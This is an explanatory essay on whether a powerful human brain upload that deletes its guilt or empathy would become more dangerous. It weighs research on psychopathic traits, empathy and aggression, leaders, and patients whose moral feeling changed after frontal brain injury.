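# Whether removing empathy or guilt would make powerful uploads more dangerous

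## Uploads, empathy and guilt: the terms and the argument

An upload, also called an emulation, is a human mind running as software, made by scanning a brain and reproducing its workings in a computer. Nobody has yet made one from a human brain. Writers have discussed uploads for decades, partly because software is much easier to speed up, copy and alter than living tissue. An upload could therefore alter its own feelings, which raises the question of whether an upload with great power over other people would become more likely to harm them if it deleted its empathy or its guilt.

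In one hypothetical case, an upload manages a national health insurer. It runs at 260 times human speed, so an eight-hour day gives it 2,080 hours of thought, a full working year at forty hours a week. It settles claims, decides which treatments the insurer covers and negotiates with hospitals. It also feels guilt. When a refusal turns out badly, it goes back through the file, redrafts its letter to the family several times and handles the next dozen similar claims too slowly to keep up with the backlog. It works out that guilt takes up about a tenth of its time. Its engineers have given it access to the settings of its own emulation, including one that switches guilt off. The upload wants to clear the backlog, which also has patients waiting for decisions, and has no wish to hurt anybody.

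### What an upload is

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives an early full account of how an upload might be made. Scientists would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes with its inputs. They would then take a particular brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run a model of the whole brain on a computer. If the unit models are good enough, the upload behaves as the original person did. Nobody needs to understand how the brain works on any larger scale, and Hanson compares the process to moving a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

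*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces the internal causes of behaviour at a chosen level of biological detail, and a simulation as a model that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style and opinions but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. The difference matters here because an emulation of a person who hesitates out of guilt would hesitate for the same reason, so it would contain a mechanism that could be removed. Philosophers dispute whether an upload would consciously feel anything, but its danger to others depends on what it does, so "guilt" can here mean whatever state plays the role of guilt in the emulated brain.

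Human uploads were still a distant prospect in late 2026. That September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly and contains just over 166,000 neurons, compared with 86 billion in a human brain. By the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, the largest piece of human brain imaged in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a model of a fly's brain steering a simulated body towards food, stopping to groom and then feeding. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) presented it as "a real uploaded animal". The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more cautious. It explains that the team chose by hand how signals from the brain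 model should drive the body, and that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault rejected the label. After a wave of similar demonstrations in September, he wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and adds that it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer. He expects the first emulations to be generic brains built from pooled data, without any particular person's memories or character.

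### Speed, copies and edits

The figure of 260 in the insurer's case comes from Hanson, who used it to illustrate what very good hardware might allow. He assumed that emulating a brain at normal speed takes 10^15 instructions per second and 10^15 bits of fast memory, and that engineers could build computers from moving parts a few atoms across. An emulated brain running 260 times faster would then fit inside a human-shaped body 7 millimetres tall and draw about 16 watts. Existing machines are nowhere near this. Schons describes a 2024 project at Fudan University in China that ran a simplified model of all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, with only a fifth to a tenth as many connections per neuron as a real brain. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, mainly because of delays in passing messages between processors. The first human uploads could well be slower than people, and one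 as fast as the insurer's manager would come later.

Copying an existing upload needs no such leap. If a computer can read out the full state of the emulated brain, it can store that state as a backup or load it into a second machine, creating two identical minds that then diverge. Copying also makes editing much easier. Because an upload could exist before anyone understood the brain's larger organisation, its engineers might not know which circuits produce guilt, but they could find out by trial and error. Hanson foresaw crude modifications, "the equivalent of neuroactive drugs", combined with the ability to rerun an experiment from the same starting point. The insurer's manager could copy itself, suppress some process in the copy, watch it settle a thousand old claims and compare the copy's decisions with its own, which a person who takes a drug cannot do.

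Andregg lists being "editable" among the attractions of a good upload. He also promises that it would keep its owner's values and moral intuitions. But an upload that can edit its brain can edit the parts those intuitions depend on, so nothing guarantees that it would keep them.

An upload could also lack guilt by accident. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current brain models still mostly omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. Hanson expected that brain models with errors in details such as the hormonal regulation of emotion would go mad or attempt suicide. The argument about deliberate deletion leaves out these failures and assumes that the edit removes only the chosen feeling, leaving memory, intelligence and every other feeling unchanged. Real edits might be much messier, but a botched edit to any feeling could make a mind dangerous,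 so it would be little evidence about guilt or empathy in particular.

### The feelings in question

"Empathy" covers several capacities, and a case from the insurer's files can show how they differ. The upload refuses to pay for a man's heart operation, he dies, and his widow writes to complain.

The upload reads the letter and understands that she is frightened about money and angry enough to go to the newspapers. That is cognitive empathy, knowing what another person feels or thinks. If her distress also distresses the upload, it has affective empathy, which means feeling something like what the other person feels. Compassion, which psychologists often call empathic concern, is caring about her well-being and wanting to help her. It does not require sharing her feelings, just as a surgeon can care a great deal about a terrified patient without being terrified.

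Suppose the upload now checks the file and finds that it misread the rules and that the insurer should have paid. Guilt is the painful feeling that it has done wrong. This feeling is about the act, and it typically prompts the upload to confess the error and make amends. A week later a similar claim arrives, and the upload reads the rules twice because it expects to feel guilty again if it gets this one wrong. That expectation is anticipated guilt, the form that matters most for preventing harm because it comes before the decision. Shame is about the self, so an ashamed upload feels that it is a bad manager, or a bad person, and may be more inclined to hide the letter than to answer it.

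These states often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A swindler may read his victims well and feel nothing for them. Someone who breaks a promise to a dead friend can feel guilty although nobody suffers, and someone who watches a flood on television can share the victims' distress without feeling guilty. So "deleting empathy or guilt" could refer to different edits. An upload that deletes only guilt might still be moved by the widow's letter. One that deletes affective empathy might keep its compassion and go on helping, but more calmly. The most drastic edit removes affective empathy, compassion and guilt, together called the "moral emotions" here. Cognitive empathy would probably survive every edit, because an upload that negotiates with hospitals needs to know what other people think. It would also keep the ability to deceive and frighten them.

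### What would make the upload more dangerous

An edit makes an upload more dangerous if it makes the upload more likely than it was before to do grave harm to others, such as killing them, ruining them or taking away their freedom. Whether the upload was safe before the edit is a separate question, and so is whether the edit makes it a worse person.

A manager could cause grave harm through indifference, malice or misguided zeal. An indifferent manager might drop cover for kidney dialysis because it no longer cares about the deaths that would follow. A malicious one would want a particular critic or rival to suffer. A zealous one might believe it is saving the health system and accept harm to the patients in its way. An edit could affect these differently. Deleting affective empathy seems likely to increase indifference, but it might weaken the kind of hatred that starts in sympathy for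 a victim.

Small changes in character matter more in a fast mind. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upload has one chance in a thousand of committing a grave abuse in each year it experiences. At 260 times human speed, it experiences 260 years per calendar year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one abuse in a calendar year is 1 − 0.999^260, or about 23%. If an edit doubles the yearly risk to two in a thousand, that chance rises to about 41%. For a human official with a forty-year career, the same doubling would raise the lifetime risk from about 4% to about 8%. The independence assumption is too simple, since two centuries of good behavior are some evidence that a mind will continue to behave well. Copying, however, adds to the risk, because an upload that edits itself and then makes a hundred copies has put the same flaw in all of them.

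### The argument and its rival

The case for thinking the edit dangerous has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Moral emotions restrain people from harming others.
2. Nothing left in the edited mind would restrain it as well.
3. External restraint does not reach a very powerful upload.
4. So the edit makes the upload more dangerous.

Premise 1 is a claim about people, and it carries over to uploads because an emulation reproduces the causes of a person's behaviour. Few would deny that guilt and sympathy restrain people to some extent, but how much is less clear. The forum essay *3. Uploading* grants that most humans have a working conscience but treats it as a weak safeguard, because societies still need locks and police. On that view, even an unedited upload is too dangerous to trust with superhuman abilities. This is in tension with the argument, because removing guilt adds danger only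 to the extent that guilt would still have restrained an upload with that much power.

Most of the dispute concerns premise 2. An upload without guilt might still have habits, principles it accepts, an interest in its own future and, depending on the edit, compassion. The premise is only that these would restrain the upload less well. Rationalists, who hold that reason alone can yield moral judgements and move an agent to act on them, have grounds to reject it. Sentimentalists, who hold that moral judgement or moral motivation depends on feeling, have grounds to accept it, at least for an edit that removes all the moral emotions. The nearest human comparison is psychopathy, a cluster of traits that combines callousness and lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour, though an upload that deleted only its guilt would not become impulsive as a result.

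Premise 3 answers the objection that courts and auditors could make up for whatever the upload has lost. External restraint means anything that stops harmful conduct from outside, including detection, punishment, retaliation and the loss of reputation or partners. Several features of uploads would weaken it. To the insurer's manager, a supervisory board that meets once a month would seem to meet about once every 22 years. Hanson noted that uploads might control their faces more deliberately than humans do, which would make lies harder to spot, and he asked which copies a court should punish for a crime that one of them committed. He was still fairly relaxed about uploads seizing power. He argued that groups that could take over by force rarely try, because the conspirators know that they might be the next victims and because some of their best friends belong to the other side. But friendship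 depends on feelings that an edited upload might no longer have, and the fear of being next depends on rough equality of power, which premise 3 denies.

A rival argument is that removing empathy and guilt would make a powerful upload less harmful. Empathy favours people who are close, visible and easy to identify with, whereas a powerful upload's decisions mostly affect people it will never meet. For example, the parents of a sick child might send photographs to their insurer and ask for a drug that costs two million dollars. The same money, spent on blood-pressure treatment, would prevent forty strokes among patients who would never learn that they had been at risk. Affective empathy favours the child. So does anticipated guilt, because refusing the child would feel like harming someone, while failing to prevent the strokes would hardly feel like an act. Proponents expect that a manager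 with neither feeling would compare the two outcomes on their merits and do less harm over thousands of such decisions. They also expect it to decide faster, which matters to patients waiting for a decision.

This argument challenges premise 1. Moral emotions may restrain people from some harms and lead them into others, so the premise has to mean that they prevent more harm than they cause. That is much harder to establish for a mind that governs millions of strangers than for one that deals with its neighbours. The rival argument also has a gap, because the comparison between one child and forty strokes matters only to a manager that cares about all forty-one patients. If the edit removed compassion along with affective empathy and guilt, the upload could do the calculation perfectly and have no reason to act on the answer, unless recognising that those patients' suffering matters is enough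 to motivate it.

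## How people with psychopathic traits behave

If moral emotions restrain people from harming others, then people who have had little guilt or affective empathy since childhood ought to do more harm than everyone else. Psychopathy is the obvious test. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong writes in *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* that psychopaths make up less than one percent of the population but commit a very large share of violent crime. These figures fit that prediction, but psychopaths are impulsive as well as callous, and the insurer's manager would lose only its guilt. The relevance of psychopathy to that manager therefore depends on how much of the violence is associated with callousness and how much with impulsiveness. Psychologists have studied this for decades and found that callousness matters less than most people would expect.

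### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most research on psychopathy in offenders relies on the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the official file and scores 20 items from 0 (does not apply) to 2 (definitely applies), so totals run from 0 to 40. Researchers typically class people as psychopaths if they score 30 or more, according to *Examining Associations Between Psychopathic Traits and Executive Functions in Incarcerated Violent Offenders*, though some use a slightly different cut-off. Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, cite estimates that 1% to 4.5% of adults in the general population and 10% to 35% of offenders are psychopaths.

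The items fall into two groups, Factor 1 and Factor 2, each with two facets. Factor 1 has an interpersonal facet, which covers lying, manipulation and superficial charm, and an affective facet, which covers shallow emotion, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 has a lifestyle facet, which includes impulsivity and irresponsibility, and an antisocial facet, which includes poor control of behaviour, juvenile delinquency and a varied criminal record.

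By this measure, deleting guilt and empathy would not turn a decent upload into a psychopath. The affective facet has only four items: lack of remorse or guilt, lack of empathy, shallow emotion, and failure to accept responsibility. Even if the edit gave the insurer's manager full marks on all four, its score would rise by at most eight points out of 40. Very different people can also get the same total, since one prisoner might score 24 mainly for charm, lies and coldness, and another mainly for brawling and drifting between jobs. *Personality disorders and violence*, a review, quotes the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and his colleagues, who warn that relying on total scores "is no longer defensible" because the parts of the score are associated with such different personalities.

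### Violence and reoffending

*The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010), a meta-analysis, compared nine tools that courts and clinics use to predict violence. It pooled the results of 28 reports that had each tested more than one tool. All nine tools predicted violence moderately well, and so did their subscales, except Factor 1 of the psychopathy checklist, which did no better than chance among men.

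Kennealy, Skeem and colleagues (2010), in *Do core interpersonal and affective traits of PCL-R psychopathy interact with antisocial behavior...*, pooled 32 results covering 10,555 people to estimate what each factor contributes beyond the other. They found a d (the difference between groups in standard deviations) of 0.40 for Factor 2 and 0.11 for Factor 1. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.40 means that a randomly chosen violent offender would outscore a randomly chosen non-violent one about 61% of the time. A d of 0.11 means this would happen about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

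Kennealy and colleagues also found that callous traits added the same small amount of risk whether or not the person was impulsive. Contrary to a popular idea about psychopaths, coldness did not multiply the danger posed by an impulsive person with a long record (d = 0.00). Similarly, among young offenders, the lifestyle and antisocial facets are the most consistent predictors of both violent and general reoffending, according to *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of research on prisoners' personalities.

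Part of the explanation is that Factor 2 includes a person's past offences, and past behaviour is usually the best predictor of similar behaviour in future. Camp, Skeem and colleagues (2013) make this point in *Psychopathic Predators?* and add that Factor 2 also picks up anger, antagonism and impulsivity, which make anyone more likely to be violent, psychopath or not. A man who hits people when he loses his temper doesn't need to be unusually lacking in guilt, since people tend to feel guilty afterwards.

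Holding Factor 2 constant may understate the effect of Factor 1. If callousness leads boys into crime, and those crimes then count towards Factor 2, the adjustment removes some of the harm that callousness caused. This concern is reasonable, since some psychologists regard criminal behaviour as a consequence of psychopathy rather than a part of it. It applies to Kennealy and colleagues' estimate of 0.11. It does much less to explain the result of Yang and colleagues, who assessed Factor 1 on its own and still found that it had no predictive value among men.

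The choice of people to study is a more serious problem. Camp and colleagues followed 158 male prisoners for up to a year, and the men's average checklist score was 25, only five points below the usual cut-off. Comparing such men with one another may show little about how they differ from the general public. Callous people with good self-control are also less likely to end up in prison, or to have their violence recorded if they do. The violence in these studies is mostly assaults and similar acts, so data of this kind would not include deaths caused by a manager that stopped paying for kidney dialysis because it no longer cared who died.

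The manager's case is closer to what psychologists call instrumental violence, which people commit for money, power or some other gain. Reactive violence is a response to provocation or threat. In a study by Camp and colleagues, one team assessed the prisoners' psychopathy with both the checklist and the 187-item Psychopathic Personality Inventory questionnaire. A separate team interviewed the men about their lifetime violence and the reasons for it, and checked the official records. A history of instrumental violence went with impulsive antisocial traits. The interpersonal and affective traits went with violence that had little motive, for instance where the offender had been neither afraid nor provoked. Camp and colleagues had expected coldness to go with instrumental violence and impulsiveness with reactive violence.

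Other studies disagree with this one and with each other. Camp and colleagues found only nine earlier studies of the question, with mixed results. Some of those were flawed because the scoring guide for Factor 1 mentions cold-blooded murder and schemes for personal gain, so a rater who knows about an instrumental crime may raise the offender's Factor 1 score because of it. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms* cites a meta-analysis in which the interpersonal facet mattered more for instrumental violence, and Factor 2 more for reactive violence. But the interpersonal facet covers charm and deceit, while the upload's edit would change the affective facet. *The Role of Psychopathy in Subtypes of Aggression and Gun Violence* reports on people outside prison who had themselves suffered violent injuries. In that group, a high affective score, which indicates little feeling for others, went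 with reactive rather than planned aggression and gun violence.

### Empathy and aggression

The checklist covers more than missing feelings, so it helps to look at studies that measured empathy by itself. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, pooled 106 results from adults in the community, students and criminals. The overall correlation between empathy and aggression was −0.11, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relation. It was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. If the scores again follow bell curves, the overall correlation means that about 54% of people with below-average empathy would be more aggressive than average, compared with about 46% of people with above-average empathy.

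This surprised the researchers, because treatment programmes for violent offenders often try to build empathy. It also casts some doubt on premise 1. If feeling other people's distress did much to stop people from hurting them, we would expect people who feel little of it to be noticeably more aggressive.

The main reply is that the studies measured empathy badly. Vachon and colleagues themselves point out that the field relies on a few questionnaires in which people describe their own empathy. Someone who bullies his colleagues may sincerely agree that he feels sorry for the unfortunate, because he is thinking of famine victims. Callous people may also not realize that they lack empathy, or may lie about it.

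*Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) pooled 192 results from children and adolescents to compare ordinary empathy scales with scales for callous-unemotional traits, which are broader and also cover traits such as lack of guilt and indifference to others. The empathy scales again had small to moderate correlations with aggression, between −0.06 and −0.26. Callous-unemotional traits had correlations between 0.30 and 0.37 and predicted every type of aggression better than empathy did. On the same bell-curve assumption, roughly 60% to 62% of the more callous children would be more aggressive than average.

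This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, and it suggests that the effect depends on which feelings the upload deletes. Losing affective empathy alone might matter little, while losing concern and guilt as well might matter much more. However, scales for callousness in children partly measure behavior, so a child who hurts others will tend to score as callous. Some of the stronger correlation may therefore be circular. The data also come from young people, whose habits and self-control are still forming, whereas an adult upload would already have both.

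Understanding other people may protect against crime more than sharing their feelings does. Van Langen, Wissink and colleagues, in *The relation between empathy and offending*, compared offenders with non-offenders across 38 studies and 6,631 participants. Offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive empathy (understanding others' feelings) but only 0.19 lower on affective empathy (sharing them). Low cognitive empathy may partly reflect low verbal ability or poor schooling, so the figures do not prove that understanding prevents crime. But they fit poorly with the familiar image of the psychopath who reads his victims perfectly and feels nothing. Song and colleagues also found evidence against that image. They pooled 42 studies with 7,463 participants and found that people with psychopathic traits did worse on tests of inferring what others think and feel, with a greater impairment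 for Factor 1 traits than for Factor 2 traits.

If some of the harm that callous people do comes from misjudging others, an upload with intact cognitive empathy would avoid those mistakes. But it would also be better at manipulating people than the average human psychopath, if it ever wanted to.

### Cooperation in economic games

Economists use games played for small sums to study decisions in which one person gains at another's expense, which prison records and questionnaires leave out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, without consulting each other, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they might get three dollars each, and if both defect, one dollar each. If only one defects, the defector gets five dollars and the other gets nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both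 defect.

The meta-analysis *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy* found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less in economic decision-making experiments. *Social preferences and psychopathy in a sample of male prisoners* cites another meta-analysis, which found psychopathy to be among the strongest negative correlates of prosocial behaviour (actions that benefit others, often with some personal sacrifice).

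The meta-analysis of economic games also found that participants with more psychopathic traits were as responsive as anyone else to whether the other player could retaliate. For example, a player who divides ten dollars has reason to offer more if the recipient can reject the split, leaving both with nothing, than if the recipient must accept it. Participants with more psychopathic traits cooperated less, but this did not reliably earn them more, since their total gains depended on the game. So a person with little feeling for others may behave tolerably as long as other people can retaliate. The argument about uploads therefore depends heavily on premise 3, the claim that external restraint does not reach a very powerful upload.

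The individual experiments are less consistent than the pooled result suggests. *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that an early study found no more defection among men with strong psychopathic traits, while a later one linked such traits to less cooperation, but only in men. Impulsivity strongly predicted defection in the general population, so it is again hard to separate the effect of coldness from that of impulsiveness. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* (Hauser, Hollerbach and Habermeyer, 2023) reviewed 16 studies of criminals in economic games and aggression tasks and also found inconsistent links between psychopathy and behavior, which varied with the task and the component of psychopathy. The stakes in the games are also only a few dollars, and keeping that much from a stranger is selfish but far less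 harmful than ruining him.

### Psychopathic traits in leaders

Leaders with psychopathic traits seem more like the insurer's manager than violent prisoners do, because they have stayed out of prison and have power over others. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 independent samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely than others to become leaders, and slightly less effective once they had. They were clearly worse at transformational leadership, which means inspiring staff and helping them develop. These results give little support to newspaper reports that one chief executive in five is a psychopath.

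These averages combine opposite results for men and women. Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were rated slightly more effective, while women with stronger tendencies were rated less effective. Harms called this a double standard in Iowa State University's (2018) announcement of the study. According to the announcement, leaders behind major scandals often have such traits and keep rising because they are rarely punished.

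The researchers also found signs that a moderate level of psychopathic tendencies might be best for a leader. Landay and Harms, explaining the results to general readers, suggested that boldness helps people make hard decisions when others are afraid to. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, a later study, tested the idea in two samples of 178 and 668 leader-subordinate pairs and found little sign of an ideal middle level. The effects depended on which psychopathic traits the leader had. Boldness also differs from lack of guilt, and an upload that removed its guilt to work faster would not gain boldness from the edit.

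Most of this research measured how well leaders did their jobs, as rated by bosses, colleagues, subordinates or the leaders themselves, and did not count the people they harmed. An insurance manager who refused valid claims might get excellent ratings from everyone at work. Evidence about mistreatment is scarcer. *Dark Triad traits and workplace bullying*, a review of 16 studies, reports that supervisors with higher psychopathy scores seemed less constrained by damage to their reputations, which let them keep abusing subordinates. This seems to conflict with the finding from economic games that such people take retaliation into account as much as others do. Perhaps they respond to a definite, immediate threat and care less about a vague loss of standing later, but this is only a guess because the two sets of studies used different measures and different people.

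Studies of leaders and prisoners are hard to compare because they often measure psychopathic traits differently. Studies of leaders mostly use questionnaires, because few companies would let a psychologist review an executive's file. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (Eisenbarth, Carrington and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which questionnaire scores for Factor 1 traits shared less than 3% of their variance with clinicians' ratings of the same traits, a correlation of about 0.17 at most. A "callous" executive in one study and a "callous" prisoner in another may therefore have very little in common, and findings about one cannot simply be applied to the other.

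### Whether psychopathy is a real condition

In *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen reviews research from 1980 to 2024 on five common claims about psychopaths, including that they are unusually dangerous and have abnormal brains. He concludes that each claim is false or lacks meaningful support. He argues that people with the diagnosis are not meaningfully more violent than other offenders and do not reliably lack empathy or impulse control. He calls psychopathy a "zombie idea" because it is scientifically dead but keeps attracting new researchers, and he says researchers have never documented a clear case of a person who fits the full description. His main concern is that American courts use the diagnosis to justify harsher sentences, including death sentences.

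Brain research gives him considerable support. Several theories trace psychopathy to faults in the medial frontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is involved in emotion and decision-making. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024), a review Larsen co-authored, collected 101 brain-imaging studies of adults. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85.4% found no significant relation between psychopathy and this region, and the significant results were scattered widely across it. Some null results may only mean that a study was too small to detect a relation, and the larger studies did find slightly fewer of them. Still, if faults in this one region caused psychopathy, more of the tests should have found a relation.

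Even low emotional response, supposedly the core of the condition, is hard to demonstrate. Eisenbarth and colleagues looked for studies that had given people both kinds of psychopathy assessment along with a task involving emotion. They found eight studies, with 131 results, and no association between psychopathy scores and responses on the tasks. Eight studies are too few to settle much, and the tasks ranged from sorting facial expressions to making decisions, none of which is quite the same as feeling guilty. Still, given these results, a high Factor 1 score shouldn't be treated as proof that a person feels nothing for others.

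Larsen's case is weaker on violence. The review by Deming and colleagues describes psychopathy as a known risk factor for crime and reoffending. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression*, a meta-analysis covering 47,622 people, found a correlation of 0.30 between total psychopathy scores and sexual aggression overall, but no significant link with rape or child molestation taken separately. These figures are compatible with the claim that Factor 1 contributes little, because total scores include Factor 2, but they are harder to reconcile with the claim that psychopathy scores barely predict danger. Larsen also compares psychopathic people with "other offenders", and someone who is only as violent as the average convict is still much more violent than most people.

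Jalava and Griffiths (2017), in *Philosophers on Psychopaths*, examined how philosophers use psychological research when they argue about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. They found systematic misreadings of four kinds of evidence: case studies, tests of whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions, experiments on learning to fear a signal, and experiments on recognising emotions in faces. Philosophers had taken mixed or modest results as proof of severe impairment, perhaps because social scientists had done so first. Supporting premise 1 of the argument about uploads by saying that psychopaths lack guilt and pointing to their behaviour invites the same error, because it ignores nearly everything in dispute.

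If Larsen is right that nobody fits the stereotype, premise 1 loses a commonly cited piece of support, but its opponents gain little. The low correlations would not show that people do fine without guilt, because the studies would not have included anyone who lacked it.

### Removing one trait and keeping the rest

No group of people differs from other people only in lacking the moral emotions. People with high Factor 1 scores tend to be deceitful and grandiose as well as cold. Their deceitfulness and grandiosity may lead them to do harm for reasons unrelated to missing guilt, so even the small extra risk associated with Factor 1 may overstate the effect of removing guilt.

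Psychopathic traits are partly independent of one another. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory, the questionnaire that Camp and colleagues gave to prisoners, has a scale called Coldheartedness, which measures a lack of social emotions such as guilt and empathy. In statistical analyses it tends to be distinct from both fearlessness and impulsive antisociality, so a person can be cold without being reckless. Poor self-control also seems to go with some psychopathic traits and not others. *Executive functions in psychopathy* (2024) pooled 50 studies with 5,694 participants on mental skills such as planning, holding back a response and keeping information in mind. Psychopathy went with small deficits overall, but these were linked to the lifestyle and antisocial traits. Interpersonal and affective traits went with no deficit, and in some cases with better performance. An upload without guilt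 could therefore probably still plan, wait and stop itself, and some theorists argue that such self-control makes a cold person more dangerous once they have power.

Kennealy and colleagues found that coldness and impulsiveness did not multiply each other's effects, which suggests that coldness should add only a little to the risk of violence in someone with good self-control. But that estimate comes from people with varying amounts of guilt and empathy, and few of them can have had none. The relation might be quite flat over the normal range and steep near zero, much as worn brakes may hardly raise a car's risk of an accident while having no brakes makes one almost certain. An upload could set its guilt or empathy to exactly zero, and correlations from ordinary samples cannot rule out a sharp rise in risk at that point.

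A child who feels little guilt may never form the habits that guilt helps to teach, such as owning up or stopping when somebody cries. The insurer's manager would delete its guilt after decades of having it, so it would already have those habits and remember why it acquired them. Its restraint might survive the loss, at least for a while. Adults whose feelings changed after a brain injury are closer to its situation than people who have been callous since childhood.

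## Adults who lose empathy or guilt

The best-known adult to lose much of his moral feeling is a patient whom researchers call EVR, the comptroller of a home-building firm. After surgeons removed a tumour from under the front of his brain, he had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower inner part of the frontal lobes. He still did well on tests of intellect, but he lost his tact, went bankrupt, and his wife and friends abandoned him. Eslinger and Damasio called his condition "acquired sociopathy". *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* recounts that they contrasted him with psychopaths, who "never learn socially acceptable patterns of behavior", whereas EVR had followed such patterns for most of his life, as the insurer's manager would have.

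### What patients know and what they do

Patients like EVR usually know how they ought to behave. Saver and Damasio (1991) reported that one such patient still had normal access to social knowledge. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe the general pattern as normal IQ and intact abstract social knowledge, but disastrous judgement in practice. Such a patient might go into business with a swindler despite being able to explain why nobody should.

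Damasio's explanation is that the patients no longer get a bodily warning before a bad choice. The evidence comes from a gambling task in which players draw cards from several packs, some of which lose money in the long run. Healthy players begin to sweat slightly before they draw from a bad pack, and they learn to avoid it. Patients with ventromedial damage don't sweat beforehand, and they keep drawing from the bad packs. The missing signal resembles anticipated guilt, because it comes before the act and depends on past punishment. But it is much broader, since it also warns people about losses to themselves, and an upload that deleted only its guilt would still fear those losses.

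The explanation is also disputed. *Impairment of Social Perception Associated With Lesions of the Prefrontal Cortex* lists three possibilities. Patients may fail to adjust when a rewarded action starts to bring punishment, may misjudge what others are thinking, or may be unable to use their social knowledge when they need it. Some evidence suggests that they have trouble reading people. In *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2005), 20 patients with this damage were worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting emotional expressions, while nine patients with damage higher up and further out in the frontal lobes were not. So the injury seems to impair cognitive empathy too, which the upload would keep.

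According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a review, ventromedial damage may impair pity, shame and guilt. *Economic and social values in the brain*, another review, lists blunted emotion and lack of empathy, but also irritability and poor tolerance of frustration. In a money-splitting game where the recipient can reject an offer, someone who had simply become cold would accept unfair offers. Patients with this damage reject them more often than healthy people do, which their irritability may explain.

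In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues found that patients with ventromedial damage were also more willing than healthy people to approve of harming one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. Approving of the push in a hypothetical case doesn't show that a patient cares about the people it would save, so the finding doesn't establish that a mind with less feeling weighs outcomes more fairly. Nor did these patients become notably generous. Greene and Haidt write that adults with frontal damage are more likely to hurt themselves than other people, but this is reassuring about the upload only if its own losses would hurt others as little as EVR's did.

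### Injury in infancy

Anderson and colleagues (1999) studied two adults, aged 20 and 23, who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities. Like patients injured in adulthood, they behaved badly towards others, ignored the future consequences of their decisions and did not improve when people tried to correct them. Unlike those patients, they also reasoned poorly about moral and social questions, and the researchers compared their condition to psychopathy. The review *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* describes the two as lacking empathy. It also cites two other studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder cognitive problems but more severe problems with social and moral reasoning.

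The obvious interpretation is that people need certain feelings to learn morality but can remember what they learned after losing those feelings. That would be reassuring about an upload that had already learned morality. However, two patients are a very small sample, and an infant's brain develops around an injury in ways that an adult's does not. The adult patients can clearly still reason about morality, but it is less clear that they still behave well, and rationalists and sentimentalists disagree about whether such reasoning can move a person to act.

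### Brain injuries followed by crime

Most people with frontal injuries do not become violent. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior* (2018), Darby, Horn and colleagues cite studies that found violence or crime in about 9% of patients with traumatic brain injury and 14% of patients with frontal lobe injury. They also searched the medical literature for people who turned to crime after a brain injury, or stopped offending once doctors had treated it, and found 17 cases. Twelve had committed violent crimes such as assault, rape or murder. The injuries were in different places, and at least seven did not reach the ventromedial area or the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex.

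To find out what the injuries had in common, the researchers used lesion network mapping. They marked each injury on a standard brain and used scans of 1,000 healthy people to see which other regions' activity normally rises and falls with activity at that spot. All 17 injuries were connected to the same network. This network overlapped with regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, weigh up rewards or think about other minds. It did not overlap in the same way with regions associated with empathy or self-control. A second group of 23 offenders, whose injuries may or may not have preceded their crimes, gave nearly the same result.

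This seems to count against the idea that the patients turned to crime because they had lost their empathy, but Darby and colleagues did not test anyone's empathy, and they say it is unknown whether the patients' moral decision-making was abnormal at all. The cases may also be unrepresentative because, as an expert told the Science Media Centre, doctors tend to write up a brain injury only if something striking followed.

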